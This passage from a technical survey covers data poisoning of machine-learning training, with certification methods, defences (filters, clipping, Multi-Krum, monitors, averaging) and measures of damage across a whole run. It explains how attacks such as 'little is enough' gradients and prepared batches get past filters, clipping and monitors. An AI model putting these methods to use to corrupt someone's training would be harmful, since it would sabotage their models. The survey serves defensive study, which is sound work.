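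This was feasible with 50 changes because linear regression with fixed features is a favourable case. Its update rule makes every iterate a linear function of the labels, plus a constant. The prediction errors are then linear in the labels too, and the sum of their squares is convex. A convex function on a box always reaches its maximum at a corner, so there is an optimal attack that moves each of the 50 labels by the full 0.5, up or down. The program also has no ReLUs or hinge losses. The only difficult decisions are which labels to change and in which direction, though there are still about $10^{74}$ combinations.

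The oscillation is weaker evidence of harm to the model, because a perfect model would also have a squared error of 0.25 on every label that the attack moved by 0.5. If the attack moved half the labels in one batch by that amount and none in the next, the perfect model's average loss would fall from 0.125 to 0 with no change in its parameters. Sosnin and colleagues don't report the clean loss or the test error under this attack, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model failed to learn.

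The run also lasted only a few dozen updates. At a constant learning rate, the oscillation would probably continue without diverging, as in the earlier example with conflicting labels.

### How far exact proofs reach

Classification is harder for the solver. Sosnin and colleagues train a linear classifier on 100 points from Halfmoons, a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents, after expanding the two coordinates into nine polynomial features. The attacker flips up to 20 labels to reduce accuracy on 40 test points. Five well-chosen flips visibly distort the boundary between the classes. With eight processor threads and an hour for each budget, the solver proved its attack optimal only for budgets below six flips. From six flips on, it returned an attack and a valid certificate, but with a gap between them. Trying every combination already works for about four flips, so the solver extended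 exact proof only slightly on this problem.

A certificate with a gap can still be useful. In all these experiments, the existing methods that prove only an upper limit on damage could not guarantee any accuracy above 0%. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets, in which a few poisoned examples make up a large share. Their program starts from limits computed the same way, so its certificate is never weaker than the ones those methods give, even when the solver runs out of time.

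All the models in the experiments have a single linear layer. The program can represent networks with ReLUs, but Sosnin and colleagues report no results for them. It can also represent optimisers such as Adam, but this requires more variables. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues note that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, has no exact encoding of this kind.

Each result also applies to only one set of starting parameters and one order of the data, so an owner who reshuffles the examples needs a new certificate. The results assume that each example has one poisoned version for the entire run, so they don't cover an attacker who relabels the same examples at every epoch, as in the attack of El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi. The results still cover an attacker who watches a single pass through the data, because with everything else fixed, that attacker could have computed in advance everything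 they see.

The certificate also assumes that the owner has the clean dataset, which someone worried about poisoning may not have. For predictions, the owner can start from the received data instead. If the attack stayed within the budget, the clean dataset is within the same budget of the received one, so an owner who proves that a prediction stays the same for every dataset in that range has proved that poison didn't change it. This is less helpful for training loss, because an owner who has already trained on the received data can look at the recorded loss. A certificate on the loss is more useful for planning, when the owner has trusted data and wants to know how much harm a future attack could do.

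*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* offers another exact approach, for wide networks. It describes training with a neural tangent kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between examples that captures how very wide networks learn. Finding the worst label flips then becomes a mixed-integer linear program, without the products of variables that make full training hard to encode. But Sosnin and colleagues point out that the kernel matches the network exactly only at infinite width, so the guarantee may be incomplete for real networks. It also covers test predictions, not whether training converges.

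### Carrying intervals through training

A certification method is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it can certify everything that is true. Exact solutions are both. Methods for larger models give up completeness, so they may fail to certify a safe model, but they never certify an unsafe one.

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues introduced such a method, Abstract Gradient Training, in 2024. It replaces each parameter with an interval that contains every value the parameter could have reached under any permitted attack. At the start of training, each interval is a single point. At every step, the method pushes the intervals through the forward and backward passes to get limits on each example's gradient. It then allows for the new poison in the current batch. If $[\delta_L^{(i)},\delta_U^{(i)}]$ contains the gradient of example $i$ when the example itself is clean, $\tilde\delta_U^{(i)}$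 is the upper limit when the example may be poisoned, and $b$ is the batch size, the upper limit on the average gradient is

$$\Delta_U=\frac1b\Big(\sum_{i=1}^b\delta_U^{(i)}+\text{the sum of the } n \text{ largest values of } \tilde\delta_U^{(i)}-\delta_U^{(i)}\Big)$$

The lower limit $\Delta_L$ works the same way. The new interval for each parameter is then

$$\theta_L^{(t)}=\theta_L^{(t-1)}-\alpha\Delta_U,\qquad \theta_U^{(t)}=\theta_U^{(t-1)}-\alpha\Delta_L$$

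Subtracting the first equation from the second shows that the interval widens by $\alpha(\Delta_U-\Delta_L)$ at every step. It can never shrink, even when training on clean data would bring all the possible models closer together.

The learner that moves halfway towards each label shows why. Suppose an attack has left $w$ somewhere between 0 and 0.5, and the next label is a clean 0. Every possible value halves, so the new range is 0 to 0.25. The interval method computes the update as $w-0.5w$ but treats the two occurrences of $w$ as unrelated. It subtracts a value between 0 and 0.25 from a value between 0 and 0.5, and gets a range of −0.25 to 0.5, which is 1.5 times as wide as the range before the update.

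For a learner with one parameter, learning rate $\alpha$ and curvature $h$, each clean step multiplies the true range by $1-\alpha h$ but the computed range by $1+\alpha h$. If $\alpha h=0.01$, a disturbance has nearly vanished after 1,000 clean steps, but its computed range is about 21,000 times its original size.

The method is loose in other ways too. It chooses the $n$ worst examples separately for every parameter, although a real attacker must choose the same ones for all of them. It also allows $n$ poisoned examples in every batch, not just $n$ in the whole dataset, but this means the certificate covers attackers who make new poison at every step, up to $n$ examples per batch. If the attacker can substitute arbitrary examples, the learner must clip its gradients, or the interval would be unbounded.

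Large batches and short runs keep the intervals narrow enough to be useful. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues trained regression networks on records of household electricity use, in batches of 10,000, and tracked upper and lower limits on test error throughout training. The limits were still informative when an attacker could slightly alter every example, but larger networks and higher learning rates made them looser. In another experiment, they fine-tuned the last layer of a network that detects abnormal retinal scans, using batches of 6,000 images, half of which showed a disease missing from its earlier training. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original network until about 600 labels per batch could be wrong.

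The calculation typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. But on handwritten digits with flipped labels, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues found that their method's guarantees were never stronger than those of Deep Partition Aggregation, which changes the training procedure by splitting the data among thousands of separate models that vote on each prediction.

### Solving one step exactly

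Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *MIBP-Cert*, try to prevent the intervals from growing by solving each training step exactly. Their earlier interval method, *FullCert* (2024), could produce limits that diverged. They illustrate the problem with a small network whose two inputs both lie between 0 and 2. Its output is

$$\max(0,x_1-x_2)-\max(0,x_1+x_2)$$

The output is never positive, because with non-negative inputs the sum is at least as large as the difference. Interval bounds treat the two terms as unrelated, so they allow an output of up to 2.

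For every training step, MIBP-Cert encodes the forward pass, loss, backward pass and update as a mixed-integer program. It solves the program twice for each parameter to find the parameter's lowest and highest possible values after the update. The next step starts from these intervals. In the one-parameter example, MIBP-Cert would correctly find that the range halves.

The benefit is largest for strong attacks. When an attacker could change every feature by up to 0.01 on a dataset of two crescents, Lorenz and colleagues' method, MIBP-Cert, guaranteed an accuracy of 81.4%, compared with 71.5% for FullCert and 69.0% for Abstract Gradient Training. For changes of up to 0.0001, all three guaranteed about 83–84%. On breast cancer data, with changes of up to 0.01, MIBP-Cert guaranteed 51% and FullCert 38%.

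The amount of computation needed can rise sharply with the strength of the attack. With 100 examples per batch, the solver explored 116 branches in the first two steps for changes of up to 0.01, and 174,552 for changes of up to 0.1.

Lorenz and colleagues argue that their intervals avoid divergence when the loss is convex, because each update moves every possible model closer to its optimum. They report no divergence in practice. But the argument leaves out the last part of each step, in which the method replaces the set of possible models with a box that contains it. Suppose a linear regression has three features, each with curvature 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with the other two. At a learning rate of 0.1, clean steps bring every real run closer to the optimum. If each parameter's error lies between −1 and 1 before a step, however, the error in any one parameter can be as large as

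$$0.9+0.09+0.09=1.08$$

after it. No single model has errors of 1.08 in all three parameters, but the new box includes such a model, and the next step starts from there. After 50 steps, the box is about 47 times as wide as at the start.

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues measured how much this matters by training a classifier with ten parameters for 14 steps on 128 points from two crescents, where the attacker could flip one label. They bounded the final parameters with several methods, some of which solved one step at a time while others treated the whole run as one problem. The table gives the total width of the intervals for the ten parameters, with the running time in seconds in brackets.

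| Method | One step at a time | Whole run at once |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 (2) | – |
| Linear program | 311.3 (66) | 207.7 (157) |
| Mixed-integer linear program | 207.5 (355) | 16.6 (9,020) |
| Mixed-integer quadratic program | 198.5 (290) | 15.3 (3,240) |

Solving each step exactly reduced the width of the bounds by less than half, while solving the whole run exactly reduced it by more than 95%, so most of the looseness comes from information the method discards between steps. The quadratic program for the whole run gave exact bounds for every parameter. When Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues retrained the model with each possible flip, at least one flip reached each bound. The quadratic program was also faster than the mixed-integer linear program. Linear programs are usually easier to solve, but this one needs many more variables to approximate the products.

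### Attackers who adapt as training goes on

The certificate of Bose and colleagues covers their online attacker, who can poison each incoming example with a fixed probability. It doesn't track intervals. It uses a function $\lambda$ that assigns a number to every possible model. Let $\theta'$ be the model after one more update, $z$ the attacker's example and $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ the harm. For any choice of $\lambda$, the long-run average harm is at most

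$$C=\sup_{\theta,\,z}\Big(\mathbb E[\lambda(\theta')]+\ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta)-\lambda(\theta)\Big)$$

The symbol $\sup$ means the highest value over all possible models and permitted examples. One can read $\lambda$ as a rough forecast of the harm still to come from a model. The definition of $C$ means that at every step,

$$\ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta_t)\le C+\lambda(\theta_t)-\mathbb E[\lambda(\theta_{t+1})]$$

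Adding up these inequalities cancels all the values of $\lambda$ except the first and last:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T\ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta_t)\Big]\le TC+\mathbb E[\lambda(\theta_1)]-\mathbb E[\lambda(\theta_{T+1})]$$

Dividing by $T$ gives the long-run result if $\lambda$ stays bounded. The inequality also bounds the expected total harm over a run of any length, so it is a certificate for a whole-run objective.

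Suppose the halfway learner's true labels are all 0. At each step, the attacker has a 10% chance of replacing the label with any number between −1 and 1, and the harm is $w^2$. Setting $\lambda(w)=1.57w^2$ gives a $C$ of about 0.048. An attacker who supplies the label 1 at every opportunity causes a long-run average harm of 0.040, so the worst possible average is between 0.040 and 0.048. Since $\lambda$ is never negative and is 0 at the start, the expected total harm over $T$ steps is at most $0.048T$ for any $T$.

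Bose and colleagues calculate such certificates for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. They restrict $\lambda$ to quadratic functions, which lets them find a good one by convex optimisation. For classifiers, the learner must also penalise large weights to keep the possible models within a bounded region. They tested classifiers on pairs of classes from three image datasets, poisoning 1% to 5% of the examples and measuring harm as the hinge loss on clean data. Three simple attacks always did less damage than the certified maximum. They also used the certificates to choose learning rates and penalties that withstand attacks better.

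These guarantees depend on knowing the distribution of clean data. Bose and colleagues avoid this requirement by choosing the learner's settings on related tasks, such as other pairs of digits, but a certificate for one task doesn't necessarily hold for another.

### Limits on the loss over a whole run

Two of these methods directly bound harm over the whole run. The exact program of Sosnin and colleagues bounds the cumulative recorded loss, and the certificate of Bose and colleagues bounds the average clean loss in the long run. But Sosnin and colleagues demonstrate theirs for only one model and one budget, so their results don't show how the bound changes as the attacker corrupts more labels, or how much poison a given learner can withstand before it stops converging.

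The exact program could also maximise the clean loss. For linear regression, the only change would be to calculate the objective from the original labels and features, while the updates still use the corrupted ones. The objective would still be convex in the labels, so the program should be about as hard to solve.

Abstract Gradient Training and MIBP-Cert certify the final model, but their intervals are valid at every step. Adding up the highest possible loss at each step therefore gives a valid limit on the total. This limit may be very loose, because the worst attack for one step is seldom the worst for another. In the example with four labels, the attacker can cause a squared error of 0.25 after any one update by changing the label for that update. Adding these four errors gives a limit of 1, but the worst single attack has a total of 0.332. This looseness would remain even if the intervals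 were exact.

None of these limits shows that training converges, since a run can have a low total loss while its parameters keep moving. The exact program could test for this by maximising the distance between the parameters at the ends of the last two epochs. If that distance were close to zero even under the worst attack, the parameters would have nearly stopped changing by then. No published work appears to have tried this, or to have computed an exact certificate on training loss for a network with a hidden layer.

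## Which defences keep training on course?

A model's owner can filter the data, limit how far any example can move the model, monitor training and intervene, or average the model's parameters across training steps. Most tests of these defences measure only the final model. The main exceptions are *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019), which counts errors over the whole run, and the work of Bose and colleagues, whose attacker maximises the average harm over time.

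### Filtering by distance from the class average

Steinhardt and colleagues studied owners who delete outliers and then train a linear classifier on the rest. If $\mu_y$ is the average feature vector, or centroid, of class $y$ and $\mu_{-y}$ that of the other class, their two filters keep an example $(x,y)$ when

$$\|x-\mu_y\|\le r_y \;\;\text{(sphere)}, \qquad |\langle x-\mu_y,\;\mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle|\le s_y \;\;\text{(slab)}$$

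The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two centroids. The owner chooses the thresholds $r_y$ and $s_y$, for instance to remove 30% of the data. The examples that can pass form the feasible set $\mathcal{F}$.

The certificate uses the worst possible training loss as a limit on the harm. If the attacker adds $\epsilon n$ examples to $n$ clean ones, the training loss of any model $\theta$, divided by $n$, is at most

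$$U(\theta)=\frac1n L(\theta;\mathcal{D}_c)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}}\mathcal{L}(\theta;x,y)$$

because the attacker can do no worse to $\theta$ than put all the poison at the permitted point where its loss is highest. The learner picks the model with the lowest training loss, so its own loss can't exceed $U(\theta)$ for any $\theta$. Suppose some classifier has an average loss of 0.02 on the clean data, and no example that passes the filter can give it a loss above 0.2. With 30% poison, the limit is then $0.02+0.3\times0.2=0.08$.

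Steinhardt and colleagues find a low limit by repeatedly choosing the worst permitted point for the current model and then updating the model against it. The chosen points also form an attack, which often comes close to the limit.

With filters built from the true centroids, no attack tested raised the test error above 4% when distinguishing images of 1 from 7 or dogs from fish, even with 30% poison. The certified limits were 7% and 10%, respectively. On IMDB film reviews, however, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain nearly 90,000 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, which gives an attacker many ways to create poison that passes the filter.

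In practice, the owner has to compute the centroids from all the data received, including the poison. The defence still protected the digits with up to 5% poison. With 30%, the attack moved a centroid far enough to rotate the slab, so points well outside the original limits passed. The error rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on dogs and fish.

The certificate also needs a convex loss and a learner that reaches the minimum. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that with a non-convex loss, an attacker could try to disrupt the optimisation and leave the learner in a bad local minimum. The limit therefore applies to the final model of a successful run, and denial-of-service poisoning tries to prevent the run from succeeding.

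### Attacks that pass the filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past five filters: the sphere filter, the slab filter, and three that remove examples with high training loss, examples far from their nearest neighbours, or examples that fit badly with the main directions of variation in the data. With 3% poison, the attacks raised the final error of linear classifiers from 3% to 24% on Enron spam and from 12% to 29% on IMDB.

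These attacks treat the filter as a constraint on the optimisation and place the poisoned examples close together. Each poisoned example then has near neighbours, and the model tends to fit the cluster, which keeps the training loss on those examples low.

The damage is much larger than the share of poison because of the loss function. Koh and colleagues note that a learner that directly minimised the number of misclassified training examples would lose little accuracy. If an attacker adds 3% poison to the data, the best classifier for the clean data makes at most that many extra mistakes, so any classifier that beats it on the combined data can be at most 3 percentage points worse on the clean part. Hinge loss doesn't cap the penalty for each mistake, so a few badly misclassified examples can outweigh many clean ones. But directly minimising the number of mistakes usually takes too much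 computation.

An attacker may not need to know which filter the owner uses. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) describes an attack that targets an undefended regression model but accounts for the risk of detection in its objective. The same attack gets past defences that make different assumptions. Some defences in this field, such as DUTI, need a clean validation set, while others, such as TRIM, do not. An attack designed for a particular defence could do even more damage.

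### When a filter can stop an online attacker

Wang and colleagues worked out when a filter can keep an attacker from steering an online learner to a chosen model $\theta^*$. Their learner uses logistic regression with labels of 1 and −1, so an example changes the parameters by

$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t=\frac{\eta}{1+\exp(y\,\theta_t^{\top}x)}\;yx$$

Every update points along $yx$, so the attacker needs examples for which $yx$ points from the current model towards the target. If the filter permits such vectors at every length down to zero, the attacker can take steps of any size and get as close to the target as they like. This filter is weak, because the number of poisoned examples needed grows only logarithmically with the required precision. No number of poisoned examples can produce the target if all permitted vectors $yx$ lie in a convex region with no point in the target direction, so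 a filter that ensures this is strong. For filters between these cases, the result depends on the details.

A filter that only limits the length of $x$ is always weak. A tighter limit slows the attacker but also removes clean examples. Filtering by distance from the centroid becomes weak once the threshold exceeds the distance between the origin and the nearer centroid. The slab filter did best in the experiments, where it could stay strong while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean examples. All these results assume that the owner sets the filter using clean data that the attacker cannot alter. Without such data, the problem of poisoned centroids described by Steinhardt and colleagues returns.

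In linear regression, even a filter that only limits the length of feature vectors can prevent divergence. If the loss is half the squared error and no feature vector is longer than $R$, the curvature of the loss on any batch is at most $R^2$. If $\alpha R^2<2$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, no step can amplify the error. At a learning rate of 0.1, this allows vectors up to about 4.4 long, whatever share of them is poisoned. The filter can therefore keep training stable even when it fails to stop an attacker from choosing the final model.

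Wang and colleagues also tested defences over the whole run, using streams of 400 or 1,000 examples in which 10% were poison. They counted the learner's mistakes on the clean examples as they arrived. The learner started with all its weights at zero, so these experiments show how well an attacker can interfere with learning from the start, unlike the earlier ones by Wang and Chaudhuri. The slab filter again gave the lowest error and the length limit the highest. Filters generally worked best when they kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples, since tighter filters slowed learning and looser ones let in stronger poison.

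The task mattered as much as the filter. On breast cancer data with nine features, clean examples quickly undid the damage. On IMDB, an attacker facing a weak filter caused more mistakes than there were poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues explain the contrast with two invented problems, both with a limit on length and a tenth as many poisoned examples as clean ones:

- If the input is 1 or −1 and its sign is the label, the attacker can't cause mistakes on more than 10% of the clean examples.
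- If each clean input has one non-zero value among 10,000, the attacker can almost certainly cause mistakes on at least half of the first million.

In the larger problem, a given coordinate appears in only about one in 10,000 clean examples. Between those appearances, around 1,000 poisoned examples arrive, and each can push on every coordinate at once.

These attackers knew the filter and chose poison that would pass it. But at each turn they used an attack designed to harm the final model, because planning over the whole stream took too much computation or required knowledge of future data. An attacker who planned further ahead might do more damage than these attacks did.

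### Clipping gradients

Per-example clipping shortens any gradient longer than a limit $c$ to length $c$. By the cancellation condition given earlier, if a fraction $a$ of the examples are poisoned, they can then halt training only once the mean clean gradient has shrunk to length $ac/(1-a)$. With 1% poison and a limit of 1, this length is about 0.01, so clipping protects early training but not the last part.

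An attacker can also stay below the limit and attack for longer. Pang and colleagues limited gradient length in their simulation of federated learning and compared a single poisoned batch with their own attack, which prepares the model first. The table shows the image classifier's percentage accuracy after the strongest version of each attack. Its accuracy was 83.4% before the attacks.

| Limit on gradient length | Single poisoned batch | Attack with preparation |
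|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 70.2 | 21.2 |
| 1 | 83.1 | 61.9 |
| 0.1 | 83.7 | 76.6 |

A clipping limit of 1 made the single poisoned batch harmless, but the prepared attack still caused a drop of more than 20 points. Only a very tight limit contained it. Pang and colleagues found that clipping also slows ordinary training, so an owner who clips too tightly does part of the damage that a slowdown attack aims for. Pang and colleagues measured the harm from the attacks as a drop at one step and did not add it up over the run.

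### What Adam's normalisation does

The optimiser Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If every gradient becomes a hundred times larger, the update stays about the same. This explains why the poisoned images of Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi could slow the training of a convolutional network under Adam but not make it diverge.

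Normalisation limits the size of a step but not its direction. When the attacker could send false gradients instead of images, making 1% of the gradients false was enough to keep accuracy at chance under Adam too. The protection seen in the image experiments must therefore come partly from the difficulty of finding images that produce the gradients the attacker needs.

Adam's running averages can also prolong a disturbance. Suppose a parameter has had a steady gradient of 1, and one poisoned step has a gradient of −1,000. With the usual settings, which keep 0.9 of the old average gradient and 0.999 of the old average squared gradient at each step, the parameter moves the wrong way by about 3 times the learning rate at that step, and by about 30 times in total over the steps that follow. The poisoned step also raises the average squared gradient from 1 to about 1,000, so clean updates shrink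 to about 3% of their normal size and take roughly 5,800 steps to recover to half of it. Clipping the gradient before it reaches Adam would prevent most of this.

### Discarding unusual gradients

Multi-Krum, a rule from distributed training, adds up the squared distances from each gradient in a batch to its nearest neighbours, then averages only the gradients with the lowest totals. The owner sets the largest share of poison the rule should tolerate.

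Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi tested the rule with a tolerance of 10%. The accuracies in the table are percentages for an attacker who sends false gradients directly. The last three columns give the percentage of poisoned images that the rule let through when the attacker had to use images. Without a defence, all three attacks held accuracy at about 10% when the attacker sent gradients.

| Attack | Accuracy, 1% false gradients | 5% | 10% | Images let through, 1% poison | 5% | 10% |
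|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 65.1 | 63.2 | 33.7 | 0 | under 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Orthogonal | 65.1 | 65.3 | 65.9 | 0 | under 0.1 | 18 |
| "Little is enough" | 41.7 | 15.0 | 10.4 | 92 | 91 | 97 |

Multi-Krum removes gradients that look extreme, but the "little is enough" attack keeps its poisoned gradients within the natural variation among clean ones. If the clean gradients vary independently around their mean with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters, two of them differ by a squared distance of about $2d\sigma^2$. A poisoned gradient shifted from the mean by $z\sigma$ in every parameter differs from a clean one by about $(1+z^2)d\sigma^2$. This is smaller whenever $z$ is below 1, so by Multi-Krum's measure the poisoned gradient is more typical than the clean ones. Yet its small shifts all push the model the same way and add up to a distance of $z\sigma\sqrt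 d$, which is more than 1,200 times $z\sigma$ in a network with 1.6 million parameters.

With 5% poison, "little is enough" images also got past Multi-Krum and sharply reduced accuracy. At 20% poison, which exceeded the rule's tolerance, Multi-Krum let through at least 85% of the poison in all three attacks. Attacks did not always succeed when much of the poison got through, and Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi found that the rule improved robustness overall but slightly reduced accuracy. They scored each run by its best checkpoint, so the accuracies don't show how much the attacks delayed learning.

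They also cite a theorem by El-Mhamdi and colleagues that gives a lower bound on the error of any robust average. The bound rises as the data become more varied and the model larger. Since no single rule is likely to suffice, they recommend combining several imperfect defences.

### Votes and penalties

An owner can also train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote. Each poisoned example reaches only one model, so it can change at most one vote, whether it biases that model or stops it from converging. If 600 models choose the right class and 400 the wrong one, fewer than 100 poisoned examples can't change the result. The guarantee covers predictions after training, and each model has much less data to learn from. Sosnin and colleagues also object that such methods do not extend to ordinary training of a single model.

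A milder option is to penalise large parameters. In one example from Bose and colleagues, a learner estimates an average with learning rate $\eta$ and penalty $\sigma$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta-\eta\sigma)\,\theta_t+\eta z_t$$

In the long run, the expected estimate is the mean of the incoming data divided by $1+\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the penalty. A penalty of 1 therefore halves the attacker's effect on the estimate, but it also halves the estimate when there is no attack. If the true average is 2, for example, the expected estimate settles at 1.

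Bose and colleagues make this trade-off explicit by choosing the learner's settings to minimise the expected loss without an attack plus $\kappa$ times the certified limit on the harm. The more the owner fears an attack, the larger they set $\kappa$. The framework also lets the owner add random noise to the updates. The certificate limits the average harm over an endless run, even against an attacker who adapts at every step, so this defence directly addresses harm over the whole run, although only for simple models.

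### Watching the run

A monitor can detect an attacker who raises the recorded loss at every step. If it stops the run whenever the recent average loss exceeds its expected value by $h$, an attacker who wants to stay hidden can add only about $hT$ to the total loss over $T$ steps. An attacker who wants to damage the final model needs far less time. The attack of Pang and colleagues, for example, does most of its damage in a single step, before a monitor can react.

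The monitor works only against poison that raises the recorded loss. Unlearnable examples lower that loss, and consistently false labels can ruin a model while the loss falls as usual. Testing on a small clean validation set reveals both problems, but not the preparation phase of Pang and colleagues' attack.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, look for that preparation by passing each incoming image through the current model and a saved earlier one and measuring how much the outputs differ. The two models tend to disagree more about poisoned images than about clean ones, because the attacker tunes the poison to the current weights. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the defence adjusts the image in small steps that lower its loss until the difference is back under the threshold.

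The table shows CIFAR-10 test accuracy in per cent. The model started at 86.3%. The clean stream lasted 100 batches. The preparation ended when the training loss reached a set level, which took one to three batches.

| Defence | After clean stream | After preparation | After final batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 75.7 | 50.4 |
| Gradient clipping | 86.2 | 79.7 | 75.1 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2 | 80.1 | 75.3 |
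| Zhu and colleagues | 84.7 | 81.2 | 77.3 |

The method did best under attack, though clipping came within about two points and is much simpler. The model still lost nine points in total, more than half of them during the preparation. Zhu and colleagues measured the drop at the final batch and the accuracy after it, so they did not test the defence against an attacker who aims to do steady harm throughout training.

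The signal also depends on how old the saved model is. With a VGG-11 network, the models disagreed more about clean images than about poisoned ones at most gaps shorter than 28 epochs. Poison planted before training would probably not give the same signal, because it isn't tuned to the current weights.

Zhu and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to keep the disagreement small. As this constraint tightened, the drop at the final batch shrank from 30 points to 5, so keeping the disagreement small weakens the attack. But the victim trained without the defence, so the test didn't measure how much of the weakened attack the defence would catch.

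### The cost of false alarms

The version of adversarial training that Zhu and colleagues tested corrects every image as if it were poison. On the clean stream, this lowered accuracy by 7 points compared with no defence. Their own method avoids most of that drop by correcting only suspicious images.

Poisoned examples are usually rare, so even an accurate detector flags mostly clean data. Suppose 100 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 90 poisoned examples and 999 clean ones. Deleting them all does little harm if the clean ones are ordinary, but detectors tend to flag unusual examples, which may be the only ones of their kind.

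Alarms that interrupt training use more computation. If a monitor raises one false alarm per 1,000 steps and each alarm sends training back 100 steps, the owner loses about a tenth of the computation. The large language models described earlier had many loss spikes without any attack, so a sensitive monitor would often stop a healthy run. An attacker who only wants to delay training can also set off alarms on purpose.

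### Stopping early, going back and reshuffling

Early stopping keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, and it limited the damage in Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi's experiments. It can't produce a better model than the best one reached during the run, so it doesn't help if the attack prevents learning from the start. With 1% poison and plain gradient descent, accuracy was well below normal even at the best checkpoint.

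Going back to a checkpoint lets training continue if the checkpoint is clean and the same poison does not return. After an attack like Pang and colleagues', the checkpoint just before the collapse looks healthy but is already vulnerable, and another poisoned batch could break it again. The owner would have to go back to a checkpoint from before the attacker began preparing the model, which was up to 1,000 updates earlier in Pang and colleagues' largest experiment. Going back also fails if the attacker can disrupt training often enough. If the owner saves a checkpoint every 500 steps and the attacker can force a restart before each save, the run never reaches the next checkpoint.

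Reshuffling removes the attacker's control over timing. Pang and colleagues note that their attack depends on a known sequence of batches, whereas ordinary training on a fixed dataset presents batches in random order. How much reshuffling helps depends on the objective. In this example, the learner that moves halfway to each label runs for 100 steps, with true labels of 0 and one label changed to 1. The table gives the clean squared error after the updates.

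| Position of false label | Final model | Sum over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Worst for the objective | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| Random, on average | 0.003 | 0.332 |

Shuffling reduces the expected harm to the final model 75-fold but hardly changes the harm over the whole run, because a false label does nearly the same total damage wherever it appears in the training order. It also doesn't stop attacks that work in any order, such as features that make every step overshoot. A stream allows only limited shuffling, since the owner has to hold examples back before mixing them. An attacker who controls the software that delivers the batches can undo the shuffle.

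### Averaging the iterates

Wang and Chaudhuri suggest using an average of recent models at each step $t$ instead of the latest one:

$$\bar w_t=\frac2t\sum_{s=t/2}^{t}w_s$$

They conjecture that this would be less vulnerable but leave testing it as an open question. For convex losses, the average is at least as good as the typical iterate, by the earlier inequality, but this doesn't guarantee protection against a particular attack.

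The halfway learner gives some support to the conjecture. After 100 steps, changing the last label leaves a squared error of 0.25 in the final iterate but only 0.0001 in the average. With averaging, the attacker's best single change is at step 50, where the averaging window begins, and it causes a squared error of 0.0004. Averaging also works well against conflicting labels. If the false labels alternate between 1 and −1, the parameter swings between ⅓ and −⅓, and the average stays close to the correct value of 0.

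Averaging is much less effective against poison that always pushes in the same direction. If each label has a 10% chance of being a false 1, the final iterate has an expected squared error of 0.04. Averaging reduces this to about 0.012, but a longer window could not bring it below 0.01, because the average settles at 0.1. If the learner still computes its gradients from the latest iterate, the parameters also keep swinging and the recorded loss stays high, even when the averaged model is nearly perfect.

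## How should the damage to learning be measured?

An owner who averages the iterates can end up with a nearly perfect model from a run whose recorded loss never fell. The attack on that run succeeded if we measure it by recorded loss but failed if we measure it by final accuracy. The choice of measure matters even more when an attack only delays learning, because several common measures don't account for time.

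The table lists seven candidates. Accuracy always means accuracy on clean data.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Final test accuracy | Test the last model | Delay, and better models from earlier in the run |
| Best validation accuracy | Take the highest accuracy of any checkpoint | Delay, and any later collapse |
| Cumulative recorded loss | Add up the losses that the learner computes | Whether the model fails at the real task or only disagrees with false labels |
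| Cumulative clean loss | Score the same iterates on uncorrupted data and add up the losses | When the harm happened, and whether the final model works |
| Accuracy gap at each epoch | Subtract the attacked run's accuracy from that of a clean run | Anything after the last epoch |
| Steps or computing cost to a fixed accuracy | Count until the model first reaches the target | Anything after the model reaches the target |
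| Share of runs that diverge | Repeat the run and count the failures | Harm in runs that don't diverge |

Cumulative clean loss is the closest of these to a whole-run objective, but the usual losses have no upper limit. A run that learns well and then diverges in its last few steps can have a higher total than one that never learns anything. Accuracy gaps avoid this because accuracy can't fall below zero. Li and colleagues define the gap at epoch $e$ as

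$$\Delta_e = A_{\text{clean},e} - A_{\text{attack},e}$$

Averaging the gaps across epochs gives one number for the whole run. In the experiment with reordered digits, the average gap over the five epochs grew with the length of the sequence, from 0.28 percentage points for 20 examples to 0.54 for 50, 0.90 for 75 and 1.02 for 100. The gap at the last epoch did not grow steadily. With one run per length, the average may simply be less noisy than the final gap.

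For delay, let $\tau(a)$ be the first epoch or step at which accuracy reaches a target $a$. The slowdown factor is

$$S(a) = \frac{\tau_{\text{attack}}(a)}{\tau_{\text{clean}}(a)}$$

and it is infinite if the attacked run never gets there. In the same experiment, clean training passed 95% in the second epoch and the run with 100 reordered examples passed it in the fifth. The slowdown factor at 95% is therefore 2.5, although the final accuracy was less than a point lower.

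### A small loss of accuracy and a long delay

The delay was much larger in Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi's Adam experiment, in which poisoned images slowed a convolutional network without making it diverge. The table gives the best validation accuracy in per cent, with the epoch it occurred in shown in brackets. Every run lasted 50 epochs.

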